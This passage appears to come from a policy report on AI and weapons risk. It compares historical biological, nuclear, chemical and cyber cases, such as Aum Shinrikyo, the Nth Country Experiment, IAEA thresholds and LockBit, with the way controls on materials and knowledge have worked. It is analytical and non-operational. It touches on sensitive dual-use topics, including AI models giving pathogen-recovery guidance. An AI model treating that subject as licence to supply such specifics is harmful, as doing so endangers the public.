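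### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo is the closest historical match to the attackers AI companies worry about. It had money, staff with some scientific background, and a leader who wanted mass death. It tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin but, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, failed at every stage. Its staff had almost no relevant biological training. When the group moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid attention, it lost some of the little know-how it had built up.

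Aum did succeed in making a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The same leader ran the chemical and biological programmes under the same secrecy, so bad management alone cannot explain why only one of them worked. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the group, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on accounts from important insiders. At its launch, he said that a trained chemist could follow a recipe, while growing bacteria required a "hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

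Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated setbacks did not dissuade the group. This matters because Righetti assumes that most would-be attackers give up. Sandbrink thinks that Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, might have succeeded if an AI laboratory assistant had tailored instructions for him and helped him find his mistakes.

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, are the opposite case. If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins sent them, he already had the organism, the equipment and decades of practice, and he needed no accomplices who might have given him away. One insider would then have done what a group with $10 million could not. The attribution is not beyond doubt, since a National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where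 the anthrax in the letters came from.

Bleek counts Aum and the letters as the only two known attempts of their kind by non-state actors. The untrained group failed and the expert succeeded, as we would expect if expertise were the barrier. But Ivins also had legitimate access to a well-equipped laboratory, so we can't tell from these two cases how much his skill mattered and how much his laboratory did.

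### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

People who study laboratory work divide tacit knowledge into kinds, which differ in how easily a machine might supply them:

- **Weak** tacit knowledge could be put into words, but usually nobody has done so, or the words are hard to find. An example is an undocumented adjustment to a standard procedure.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is in the body, like the muscle memory of handling a pipette.
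- **Communal** tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members each know a part of the work.

Weak tacit knowledge can stay hidden, as a case from physics shows. During the Cold War, Western laboratories could not match Soviet measurements of the quality of sapphire, and some Western scientists suspected the Soviets of making the numbers up. The Soviet scientists hung the sapphire from a greased thread to measure it. After the Soviet Union broke up, a visiting Russian showed British colleagues that he greased the thread with oil from his own skin instead of animal fat. That detail fits in a sentence, but the British scientists still needed about a year of practice to get the same results.

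Some know-how also depends on where it is used. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year at a laboratory in New York learning one manual step in an experiment. He mastered it there but could no longer do it after he went home, and his colleagues suspected that a difference in the water was the cause.

Sandbrink expects AI assistants to have little effect on access to somatic knowledge but to make weak and communal knowledge easier to get, because one system can draw on many disciplines and answer the user's particular question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and give advice through video and audio during an experiment.

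Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more doubtful about communal knowledge. She thinks it consists of habits and ways of cooperating that disappear when a team breaks up and that combining several textbooks would not recreate. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad. She argues that where the important knowledge was communal, this policy kept dangerous teams together and maintained their skills.

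### How hard are the missing skills to learn?

The disagreement about AI is over which of these skills an attacker would need. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would let amateurs make biological weapons, and that each time they looked at one early stage of the work. After designing an agent, an attacker still has to produce, stabilise, test and spread it. Each stage requires different skills, and someone has to make the stages fit together. Nuclear weapons also require more than a design. She told Hear This Idea that Libya got a bomb design from a Pakistani smuggling network but had nobody with the expertise to use it.

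She also thinks novices would struggle to use AI advice because they cannot tell when it is wrong. Users would have to adapt even correct instructions to their own laboratory. Experts would benefit more from the same tool, though they too would have to test its suggestions in the laboratory.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that AI safety assessments wrongly treat the need for tacit knowledge as a safeguard. They divide technical success into elements such as choosing between options, getting supplies and recovering from mistakes, and claim that a language model can explain these in words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, argues that know-how is no longer tacit once someone has put it into words.

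Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, who attacked Oslo and the island of Utøya in 2011. He had no real scientific training, but he built a bomb using information from the internet and kept going when things went wrong. They consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They conclude that a motivated person can do difficult technical work without an apprenticeship.

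The case shows that amateurs can sometimes do such work from written sources. It provides little evidence of how often they succeed, because nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up. The case also involved only chemistry. Aum managed chemistry but failed at biology, so success in one is weak evidence about the other, even if the number of difficult steps is similar.

Brent and McKelvey questioned three AI models from 2024 and found that they gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. This is better evidence that models can put the know-how into words than that novices can use it, because the test consisted of dialogues with the models. Only trials in which novices do the lab work can show how much of the guidance they could follow.

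In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, make a more detailed case that the barrier is low. They object to treating all laboratory skill as one thing. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. They put the time needed to learn to follow a whole procedure reliably, or to recognise common failures, at weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, they estimate, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

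They accept that the last kind of skill is a real obstacle, but think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic ones. Those are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. These figures are good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but weaker evidence about attackers, since students have teachers, equipped laboratories and friends to ask for help, while an attacker must do without most of these or risk discovery.

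The two sides disagree partly because they imagine different weapons. State programmes spent many years on bulk production and on designing bombs that would not destroy their contents. Those stages matter much less in Righetti's scenario, where a few people start an epidemic and the virus spreads by itself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence about these later stages is therefore strongest for weapons that resemble older military ones. Her evidence about failed copying and unreliable laboratory work applies more widely.

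Even if SecureBio's learning times are right, expertise is still a barrier. Righetti's estimates of how quickly people give up imply that boredom or discouragement alone would stop most would-be attackers from learning skills that take months. A tool could therefore be dangerous just by speeding up the learning, even if a determined student could learn the same skills without it.

The two views also lead to different tests for a capability threshold. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a model's ability to recite an accurate procedure is weak evidence of a dangerous capability, and regulators should watch what scientists can do with AI before they restrict it. She would put more effort into export controls and inspections, which can interrupt a hidden programme even when they don't catch anyone. If SecureBio is right, regulators who wait for proof that AI helps at every stage will act too late,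 because help with the basic stages could be enough.

### Why a record of failure is weak evidence

There have been very few attempts, so the record cannot rule out a success rate of one in five, which would be alarming if many more groups tried. If the Iraqi, South African and Aum programmes had each had a one in five chance of producing a weapon of mass casualties, the chance of all three failing would still have been about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

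The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of expertise. The American and Soviet programmes had the most skilled staff but also the most money. Alexander Montgomery, another of the book's reviewers, argues that the Soviet programme had so many other problems that its failure to produce genetically engineered weapons is a poor test of whether engineering them is hard.

Some weapons programmes are much better known than others. Interviews with former staff have revealed a lot about the Soviet programme, and Danzig's team could question Aum members in prison. But NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that the group's failed biological work has received far less attention than its successful chemical attacks. Researchers usually learn about a secret programme after it has collapsed or someone has exposed it, so programmes that are still running successfully will be missing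 from their sample.

The lack of attacks may also reflect a lack of interest. Philip Egert, who also reviewed the book, points out that terrorists can choose quicker and more reliable methods than a biological weapon that may never work. Public warnings can affect that choice. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that his organisation noticed biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Aum's leader came to suspect that such talk was a trick to make terrorists waste their time.

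Most importantly, none of these groups had AI. Their failures show how hard the work was with documents and whatever colleagues they could find. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley can fairly reply that people made the same argument about earlier technologies, and that machines often create new problems that take expertise to solve. But AI can answer a beginner's questions, which a DNA synthesiser cannot do. The long record of failed predictions about earlier technologies is a reason to demand evidence about AI, but it is only weak evidence of how much AI would help.

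### Hacking skill in a package

Well before capable AI, people with little expertise could hack by running programs that others had written. A finished program captures much of its maker's skill, so the person running it need not understand how it works.

In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that came from the US National Security Agency. One of them exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for which Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier. Within 28 days of the leak, a program called WannaCry was using the exploit to spread between computers, locking files and demanding a ransom. By comparison, the staff at Stepnogorsk needed five years, even though they had a sample, 400 pages of documents and eventually the designers themselves.

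WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, and the British health department put the cost to the service at £92 million. Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, estimated worldwide losses of about $4 billion. In June 2017, NotPetya used the same leaked exploit, among other methods, to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It was disguised as ransomware but destroyed data. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion, and the shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million.

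The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, so neither attack was the work of novices. The two cases show that a state can acquire another's expertise within weeks through a leaked tool, and that the harm can far exceed the attacker's gain. WannaCry's operators collected only about $140,000 in ransoms.

Ransomware gives a better idea of what packaging does for less skilled people. In ransomware as a service, developers write the program and run the payment systems, and affiliates use them to attack victims for a share of the ransom. LockBit, one of the largest such groups, usually kept 20% of each ransom. The US Justice Department said in 2024 that LockBit had hit more than 2,500 victims in at least 120 countries and taken at least $500 million. Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, estimated total ransomware payments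 at about $1.25 billion in 2023 and $814 million in 2024, not counting lost business and repairs.

Renting the program removed some barriers for affiliates, but they still had to break into a network, or buy access from someone who had, and then persuade the victim to pay. These remaining steps stopped many of them from making money. When Britain's National Crime Agency took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, it identified 194 affiliates, of whom up to 114 had paid to join but never earned anything.

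The other 80 or so affiliates were enough to make LockBit one of the most damaging criminal groups in the world. This complicates the usual question about AI and hacking, which is whether a model lets a novice carry out an attack. A model useful only to experts could also enable more novices to carry out attacks, if it helped one skilled developer write a better program for hundreds of affiliates to rent.

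## Nuclear and chemical controls: limits on materials

Governments have controlled nuclear and chemical weapons mainly by limiting materials, because people can't make these weapons without them. Unlike a stolen hacking tool, which works as soon as someone runs it, a stolen bomb design is unusable without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Chemical weapons need ingredients that someone has to make or buy. The United States has also tried to restrict knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons.

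### Secret from birth

Under American law, information about nuclear weapon design is "born classified" (National Security Archive, 2025). It is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The rule applies even if a physicist who has never seen classified material works out part of a bomb design from library books.

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a radical American magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's conjectures about how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy sued to stop it and eventually failed. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, describes how the attempt backfired. The lawsuit drew attention to the article, led officials to confirm some of Morland's guesses, and made gathering such information a civil liberties cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed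 1956 report on hydrogen bombs, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

To enforce the rule in public, the government had to reveal which guesses were worth suppressing. Controls on plutonium don't have this problem, because telling people that plutonium is dangerous doesn't give them access to it. The leak probably did little harm, since a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and anyone who wanted to build one still had to get the material for the atomic bomb.

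### The Nth Country Experiment

Fifteen years before the *Progressive* case, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much protection secrecy gave. Intelligence analysts were worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Livermore wanted to know whether a few well-trained people could design a credible nuclear weapon with modest effort and no secret information.

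The laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics and worked on it half-time from May 1964. Robert Selden, another recent PhD, joined them full-time in March 1965. Pipkorn later left for a regular job there, so Dobson and Selden finished the design. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden said he knew nothing about explosives except that TNT was one.

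According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the physicists could use any public source and ask for help with computing, but they had to avoid secret material. They put every technical question to a supervising committee in writing, so that nobody's reaction could give them a hint. One of them, Selden, once heard a colleague next door say "detonation" while drawing on a blackboard, and left before he could hear more. Because weapon designs are classified from the moment they are created, the physicists also had to lock up their own notes.

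The weapon had to be powerful enough that having a few would give a small country more influence abroad. The physicists also had to assume that they could have any material in any shape. This removed the problems of buying materials and manufacturing parts, so the experiment tested only design.

Livermore had expected the work to take a year. It took two and a half, but the physicists worked part-time, so the total effort was only about three person-years. The physicists added to that effort by choosing the harder of two known types of bomb, partly because it was more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. But the three person-years don't include the work of the senior Livermore staff who stood in for the experimental teams a real country would have needed.

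Government censors have removed most of the evidence about whether the bomb would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubted that it would have, citing a surviving line in which the reviewers said confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 are evidence that it would have. They show that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told officials in briefings that the experiment had succeeded. Dobson also recalled Frank saying that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The laboratory evidently thought the design would work, though nobody could be sure how well.

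When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. Livermore selected its staff strictly, and these three were "in the top quartile of US Ph.D. physicists", so they were not novices. But a quarter of a country's physics PhDs is still a lot of people, and if design skill had been the only barrier, many governments could have hired enough people who had it.

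Plutonium was a much bigger obstacle. The report estimated that a reactor and processing plants able to make about 50 kg a year would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. It did not estimate the cost of the design work, but at $50,000 a year for each physicist, a generous figure for the 1960s, three person-years would have cost $150,000. Building the plutonium facilities would have cost 400 times as much.

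### What a paper design leaves out

The rule that any material could take any shape also removed much of the work that depends on tacit knowledge. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their 1995 study, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing and building nuclear weapons both require such knowledge. They studied the history of weapons programmes and interviewed American designers, who told them that a physicist with a relevant background needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put his knowledge into a secret textbook and given up.

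The first plans for Los Alamos provided for 43 people. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000, mostly because practical problems that had looked simple turned out to be hard. The Soviet Union then took four years to copy an American bomb from a spy's detailed description, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and still took five years to build a bomb.

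Those delays reflect more than a lack of tacit knowledge, because both countries were also building the industry to make plutonium. Livermore did not have to build one when it opened in 1952, because it could draw on the American stockpile as well as Los Alamos's documents. Its first two test bombs still failed, one so badly that it left its tower standing, though the designers had deliberately tried something new. The first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all seem to have worked, so the missing skills delayed these programmes without stopping them.

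Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies but had not built a bomb by 1991. MacKenzie reports that it lacked skilled staff to enrich uranium and to design the weapon. Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq to take a harder route to fissile material.

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure, but is unlikely to stop it. The delay is still valuable because it gives other governments time to notice and respond. However, the delay may shrink as manufacturers gradually build skills into machines that anyone can buy.

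MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might put together a crude bomb fairly quickly. Weapons programmes had little reason to try, because the fissile material cost so much that saving money on the design made no sense. A group that could buy or steal the material would have a reason to try. Governments depend more on controlling the material when they are less certain that a lack of skill will stop such a group.

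### The significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, bases its inspections on a **significant quantity**. This is the approximate amount of material from which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, the IAEA counts only uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is highly enriched and 75 kg if it is not. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is less than 1% in natural uranium.)

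These amounts allow for material lost in processing and manufacture, so they are larger than the smallest amounts that could explode. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, says that people often mistake them for that minimum. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure.

The IAEA tries to inspect often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits. If someone at a plant could secretly remove 2 kg of plutonium a month, inspectors would have to come every four months if a significant quantity were 8 kg, and every two months if it were 4 kg. Moore says halving the plutonium figure would roughly double the number of inspections, which the chronically underfunded agency could not easily afford. The 8 kg figure therefore persists partly because a lower one would cost more,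 and a state that could make a bomb from less might do so even if the IAEA met its inspection targets.

### Where the 20% line came from

The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to more than 90%. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the 20% line to a 1954 memorandum. President Eisenhower had offered to share peaceful nuclear technology, and his National Security Council wanted fuel for foreign research reactors to be "of less than weapons grade", a term that had no official definition at the time.

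Lawrence Hafstad, who ran reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed basing limits on how enriched the uranium was. Information from Los Alamos indicated that uranium enriched to 10% was unsuitable for any practical weapon, so he considered it "safe in any quantity". Between 10% and 20%, he would let a country have only a limited amount, which fell as enrichment rose, to about 31 kg at 20%. He thought making a bomb from that much would "require the utmost ingenuity".

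Hafstad apparently allowed fuel enriched to as much as 20% because, at that level, the reactors needed only 20–25% more uranium-235 than American reactors using weapon-grade fuel and performed nearly as well. The limit on quantity was meant to offset the extra danger.

The limit on quantity did not last. Hafstad had expected most foreign customers to want very small reactors, but many bought larger ones that each held 20–30 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment. One reactor could use up nearly all of a country's allowance even before it needed new fuel. In 1958, the United States abandoned the enrichment limit as well and began exporting weapon-grade fuel, almost 18 tonnes of it by 1978. As fears about the spread of nuclear weapons grew, it then restored the 20% limit but not the limit on quantity. By 1980, an international study called 20% a "fully adequate" barrier to use in weapons, although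 Hafstad had considered it adequate only for small amounts.

### Chemicals that industry also needs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but cannot ban every chemical that could go into one, because industry needs many of them. It lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules and sets different rules for each. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, published by the organisation that carries out the treaty's inspections, gives the criteria that states must consider:

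- **Schedule 1** is for chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, close chemical relatives of those already listed, other highly toxic chemicals suited to weapons, and ingredients for the final step of making them. They have little or no peaceful use.
- **Schedule 2** is for other chemicals toxic enough to be used as weapons, and for important ingredients. Industry does not make them in large commercial quantities.
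- **Schedule 3** is for chemicals that states have made or used as weapons, others that might serve as weapons, and ingredients for chemicals in the stricter schedules. Industry may make them in large quantities.

A country may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* requires a licence to possess any amount, with narrow exemptions, such as for diagnostic kits. Under this form of tiered access, officials and technical experts visit the laboratory before granting a licence, and a police adviser reviews its security.

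For the other chemicals, the rules depend on how much a site handles in a year:

| Chemicals | Site must declare its activity above | OPCW may routinely inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals under special limits | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes (30 for some types) | 200 tonnes |

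The Schedule 2 limits apply to producing, processing or consuming a chemical, while the Schedule 3 limits apply only to production. Britain also collects figures on smaller amounts for its national totals, but these do not lead to inspections. In *Thresholds*, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention describes the inspection limits as generally ten times the declaration limits. The ratio is exactly ten for all three groups in Schedule 2, but not for Schedule 3 or the unlisted chemicals. Using the same ratio throughout Schedule 2 looks more like an administrative convenience than the result of measuring each group's danger separately.

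Schedules 2 and 3 have almost the same toxicity criteria. The clearest difference is the volume of industrial production, and a chemical that armies have already used as a weapon can be in Schedule 3, the loosest schedule, if industry needs it in bulk. UK government inspection guidance (2016) describes the schedules as "roughly based on the degree of commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare".

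Commercial use makes a chemical more expensive to restrict but no less poisonous. If companies shipped one chemical 1,000 times a year and an equally dangerous one a million times, a $100 check on each shipment would cost $100,000 a year for the first and $100 million for the second. If the checks prevented $1 million of expected harm a year in each case, they would be worthwhile only for the first. Hafstad similarly accepted 20% fuel because a stricter limit would have made the reactors less useful.

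Looser limits on common chemicals have a drawback, because theft is easier to hide when a plant handles large quantities. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes a year and can account for 99.9% of it still cannot account for 10 tonnes. The treaty's larger thresholds are therefore better suited to finding an army's stockpile than a terrorist's batch. A group working on the scale of Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack would have no reason to handle 30 tonnes of any chemical. Licensing small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals partly closes this gap, unless the group makes them in secret.

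### Why limits on materials are easier to enforce

An inspector can weigh plutonium, measure the enrichment of uranium or test what is in a drum. The other side can check each result, which matters when the two governments do not trust each other. The material also has to be kept somewhere, and an owner who gives away a kilogram has a kilogram less, whereas Morland could publish his article and still know everything in it. Limits on quantity would be much less useful for bacteria, because they multiply.

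The materials also come from relatively few places. MacKenzie says that making fissile material, meaning plutonium or uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, has usually required far more money and staff than designing the weapon, and been far more visible. Up to 45,000 workers built the American reactors that made the first plutonium. American intelligence knew South Africa's programme well, even though it was small and secret.

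The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with the four countries outside it. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals with them, apart from some dilute mixtures and consumer goods, and need a government end-use certificate before exporting most Schedule 3 chemicals to them. This gives countries that want to buy these chemicals a commercial reason to join the treaty and accept inspections.

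These controls weaken once a country can make the material itself. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, wrote that Iran would keep its nuclear expertise and probably the key materials for a bomb. People who know how to rebuild a plant may survive its bombing.

Nine states have nuclear weapons today, well short of the 15 or 20 that Kennedy feared by the 1970s. Material controls are probably part of the reason, since the Nth Country Experiment showed that design secrets were a weak barrier even in the 1960s. But alliances, treaties and lack of interest also kept countries from building bombs, and nobody can say how many would have built them without the controls.

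### Compromises or danger points?

Critics can fairly object that the people who set these limits considered more than danger. Hafstad compromised between safety and reactor performance, the IAEA's figures depend partly on its budget, and the chemical schedules allow for industrial use. If a limit does not mark the point where a material becomes dangerous, punishing a country for crossing it may seem arbitrary.

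There is no exact enrichment level at which uranium becomes dangerous. Hafstad wrote that Los Alamos could set "no definite upper limit" on the enrichment that was safe. Making a bomb gets easier as enrichment rises, without a sudden jump at 10% or 20%, so setting a limit requires a judgement about how much danger to accept. A limit that many governments recognise and inspectors can check is more useful than a slightly better one that nobody has agreed to.

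A dispute over new reactors shows how a compromise can still be in the wrong place. Existing power reactors mostly use fuel enriched to less than 5%. Many planned ones would use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10% and 20%. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, many would use fuel just below 20%, and two American demonstration plants would need several tonnes of it. Designers have good reason to stop just short of 20%, because the strictest rules apply only above that level. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* points out that HALEU never falls into the highest security category under American or international rules, in any quantity.

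In 2024, Scott Kemp and four other specialists argued in *Science* that high-assay low-enriched uranium could be used in a bomb and that the civilian enrichment limit should fall to 10% or 12%. Cosgrove and Read (2024) found this unconvincing. In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, they replied that the limit should be set by weighing risks against benefits, and that Kemp's group had almost completely dismissed the harm a lower limit would do to nuclear technology.

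Cosgrove and Read are right that a limit has to take account of benefits, but this does not show that 20% is the right limit. Hafstad weighed the benefits and still wanted to restrict how much 20% fuel a country could have. Keeping his 20% limit without restricting quantity, as reactors come to need tonnes of fuel, drops one of the two controls he wanted.

Both sides asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, to assess the risk. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the agency's head, Jill Hruby, announced plans to commission a study from the National Academies. She listed the type of reactor and the enrichment, form and quantity of its fuel as important factors.

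## Biological research controls: limits on pathogens, experiments and ordered DNA

Limiting quantity works for plutonium but would do little to control bacteria, because a single bacterium that divides every half hour could, with enough food, have about a trillion descendants in 20 hours. Most people who work with dangerous microbes are also trying to prevent or cure the diseases these microbes cause. Governments have therefore set limits on particular organisms, kinds of experiment, and the DNA that companies make to order.

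### Lists of organisms

In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacist groups, bought plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud over how he ordered them. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating shipments of the most dangerous organisms and toxins, which American law calls select agents. After the anthrax letters, a 2002 law extended the controls to possession. Laboratories that keep select agents must register with the government and secure them, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access.

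The health department lists threats to people, and the agriculture department lists threats to animals and plants. By law, the health department must consider how badly exposure harms people, how contagious the agent is and how it spreads, whether treatments and vaccines work, and whether groups such as children are especially vulnerable. The law does not weight these criteria, so officials rely on judgement. The department must review its list at least every two years. The two lists together contain roughly 60 agents, and the most dangerous have needed extra security since 2012.

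The rules cover any amount of a listed organism. They exempt small quantities of listed toxins because toxins do not reproduce, much as the chemical weapons treaty exempts small quantities of many chemicals. Without registering, a researcher may hold up to 1 mg of botulinum toxin or up to 10 g of the least potent listed toxins, which is 10,000 times as much.

A list can only contain what officials already know about. SARS appeared in 2003, but officials did not add the virus to the list until 2012. They added the 1918 influenza virus in October 2005, after government scientists had rebuilt it. Officials considered going beyond named organisms when they wrote the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). They accepted that other genetic sequences could be dangerous too, but kept to the cruder list of names because they concluded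 that biologists knew too little about what makes a microbe harmful to write criteria that every company could apply consistently.

The select agent rules apply whether or not the person holding the organism could do anything dangerous with it. They are more useful against someone like Harris, who needed a supplier, than against experts. An expert may have permission to handle a listed organism, as Bruce Ivins did, or the skill to make an unlisted one more dangerous. Most listed organisms also occur in nature, so a person may be able to obtain one without going through a registered laboratory.

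The best evidence on how the rules affected science is mixed. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. The number of papers and authors rose, but each paper took two to five times as much research funding as before, and scientists left the field faster than they left research on an unregulated bacterium. The rules may not explain all of the higher cost, because biodefence funding surged after 2001, and a field that suddenly gets much more money often spends some of it on buildings and training before the papers appear.

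### Seven kinds of experiment

In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but the result suggested that similar work on a human virus could be dangerous. The following year, American researchers announced they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Neither virus was a select agent, and the danger came from what the scientists had learned to do.

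A committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed a different sort of line in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It named seven "experiments of concern", defined by their results rather than by the organism, and recommended that other scientists review such work before it began. In 2026, the US government banned federal funding for a very similar set:

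| Fink report, 2004: review first | US policy, 2026: no federal funding |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt useful immunity or a vaccine's effect |
| Make a microbe resist useful drugs | Make an agent resist useful treatment or prevention |
| Help a microbe evade detection | Help an agent evade detection (same item as resistance) |
| Make a microbe more harmful | Make an agent's effects more harmful |
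| Help a microbe spread | Make an agent more stable, transmissible or easy to disperse |
| Change which species it infects | Change which species or tissues it infects |
| Help turn an agent into a weapon | No equivalent |
| No equivalent | Make people, animals or plants more susceptible |
| No equivalent | Recreate an eradicated or extinct agent |

These categories include a lot of ordinary medical research. For example, before doctors rely on a new antibiotic, they want to know how easily bacteria become resistant to it, and finding out can mean growing resistant bacteria. This overlap matters much less if experiments in these categories prompt a discussion with colleagues than if they are banned. The Fink committee wanted scientists largely to govern themselves, with advice from a new national board, and the government created one, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

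### The bird flu papers

The board's hardest case came in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

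The government asked the board for advice, and in December 2011 the board recommended that both papers report their general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government passed this recommendation on to the teams and the journals. Scientists with a good reason to see the details, such as those tracking bird flu outbreaks, would get them privately. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause eventually lasted a year.

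In March 2012, the board reversed itself and voted to publish revised versions of both papers in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions made the immediate danger look smaller, in part because Fouchier's ferrets had not died when they caught the virus through the air. The board had also heard that the findings could help countries recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody had found a workable way to share the details privately. A World Health Organization meeting in February had concluded that it could not be done quickly, and American law made it awkward to send restricted information abroad. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting had been set up to favour publication.

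The board's reversal reflected the difficulty of controlling the information as much as the danger it posed. The board had proposed tiered access to the knowledge, but no system existed to decide who qualified or to keep the details secret once hundreds of people had them. The scientists had also already done the experiments and discussed them with colleagues, so redaction could at best have slowed the spread.

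The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of weapons-related technology under European Union rules and told him he needed a licence to send it to *Science*. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. His employer then challenged the requirement in court. European rules exempt basic scientific research, but a Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the exemption did not cover the paper. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already had his licence and so had nothing to gain from the case, which left the legal question open. If the first court was right, an official can decide whether a European biologist may publish, even when a journal and a scientific advisory board have approved the paper.

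### From a pause to a ban

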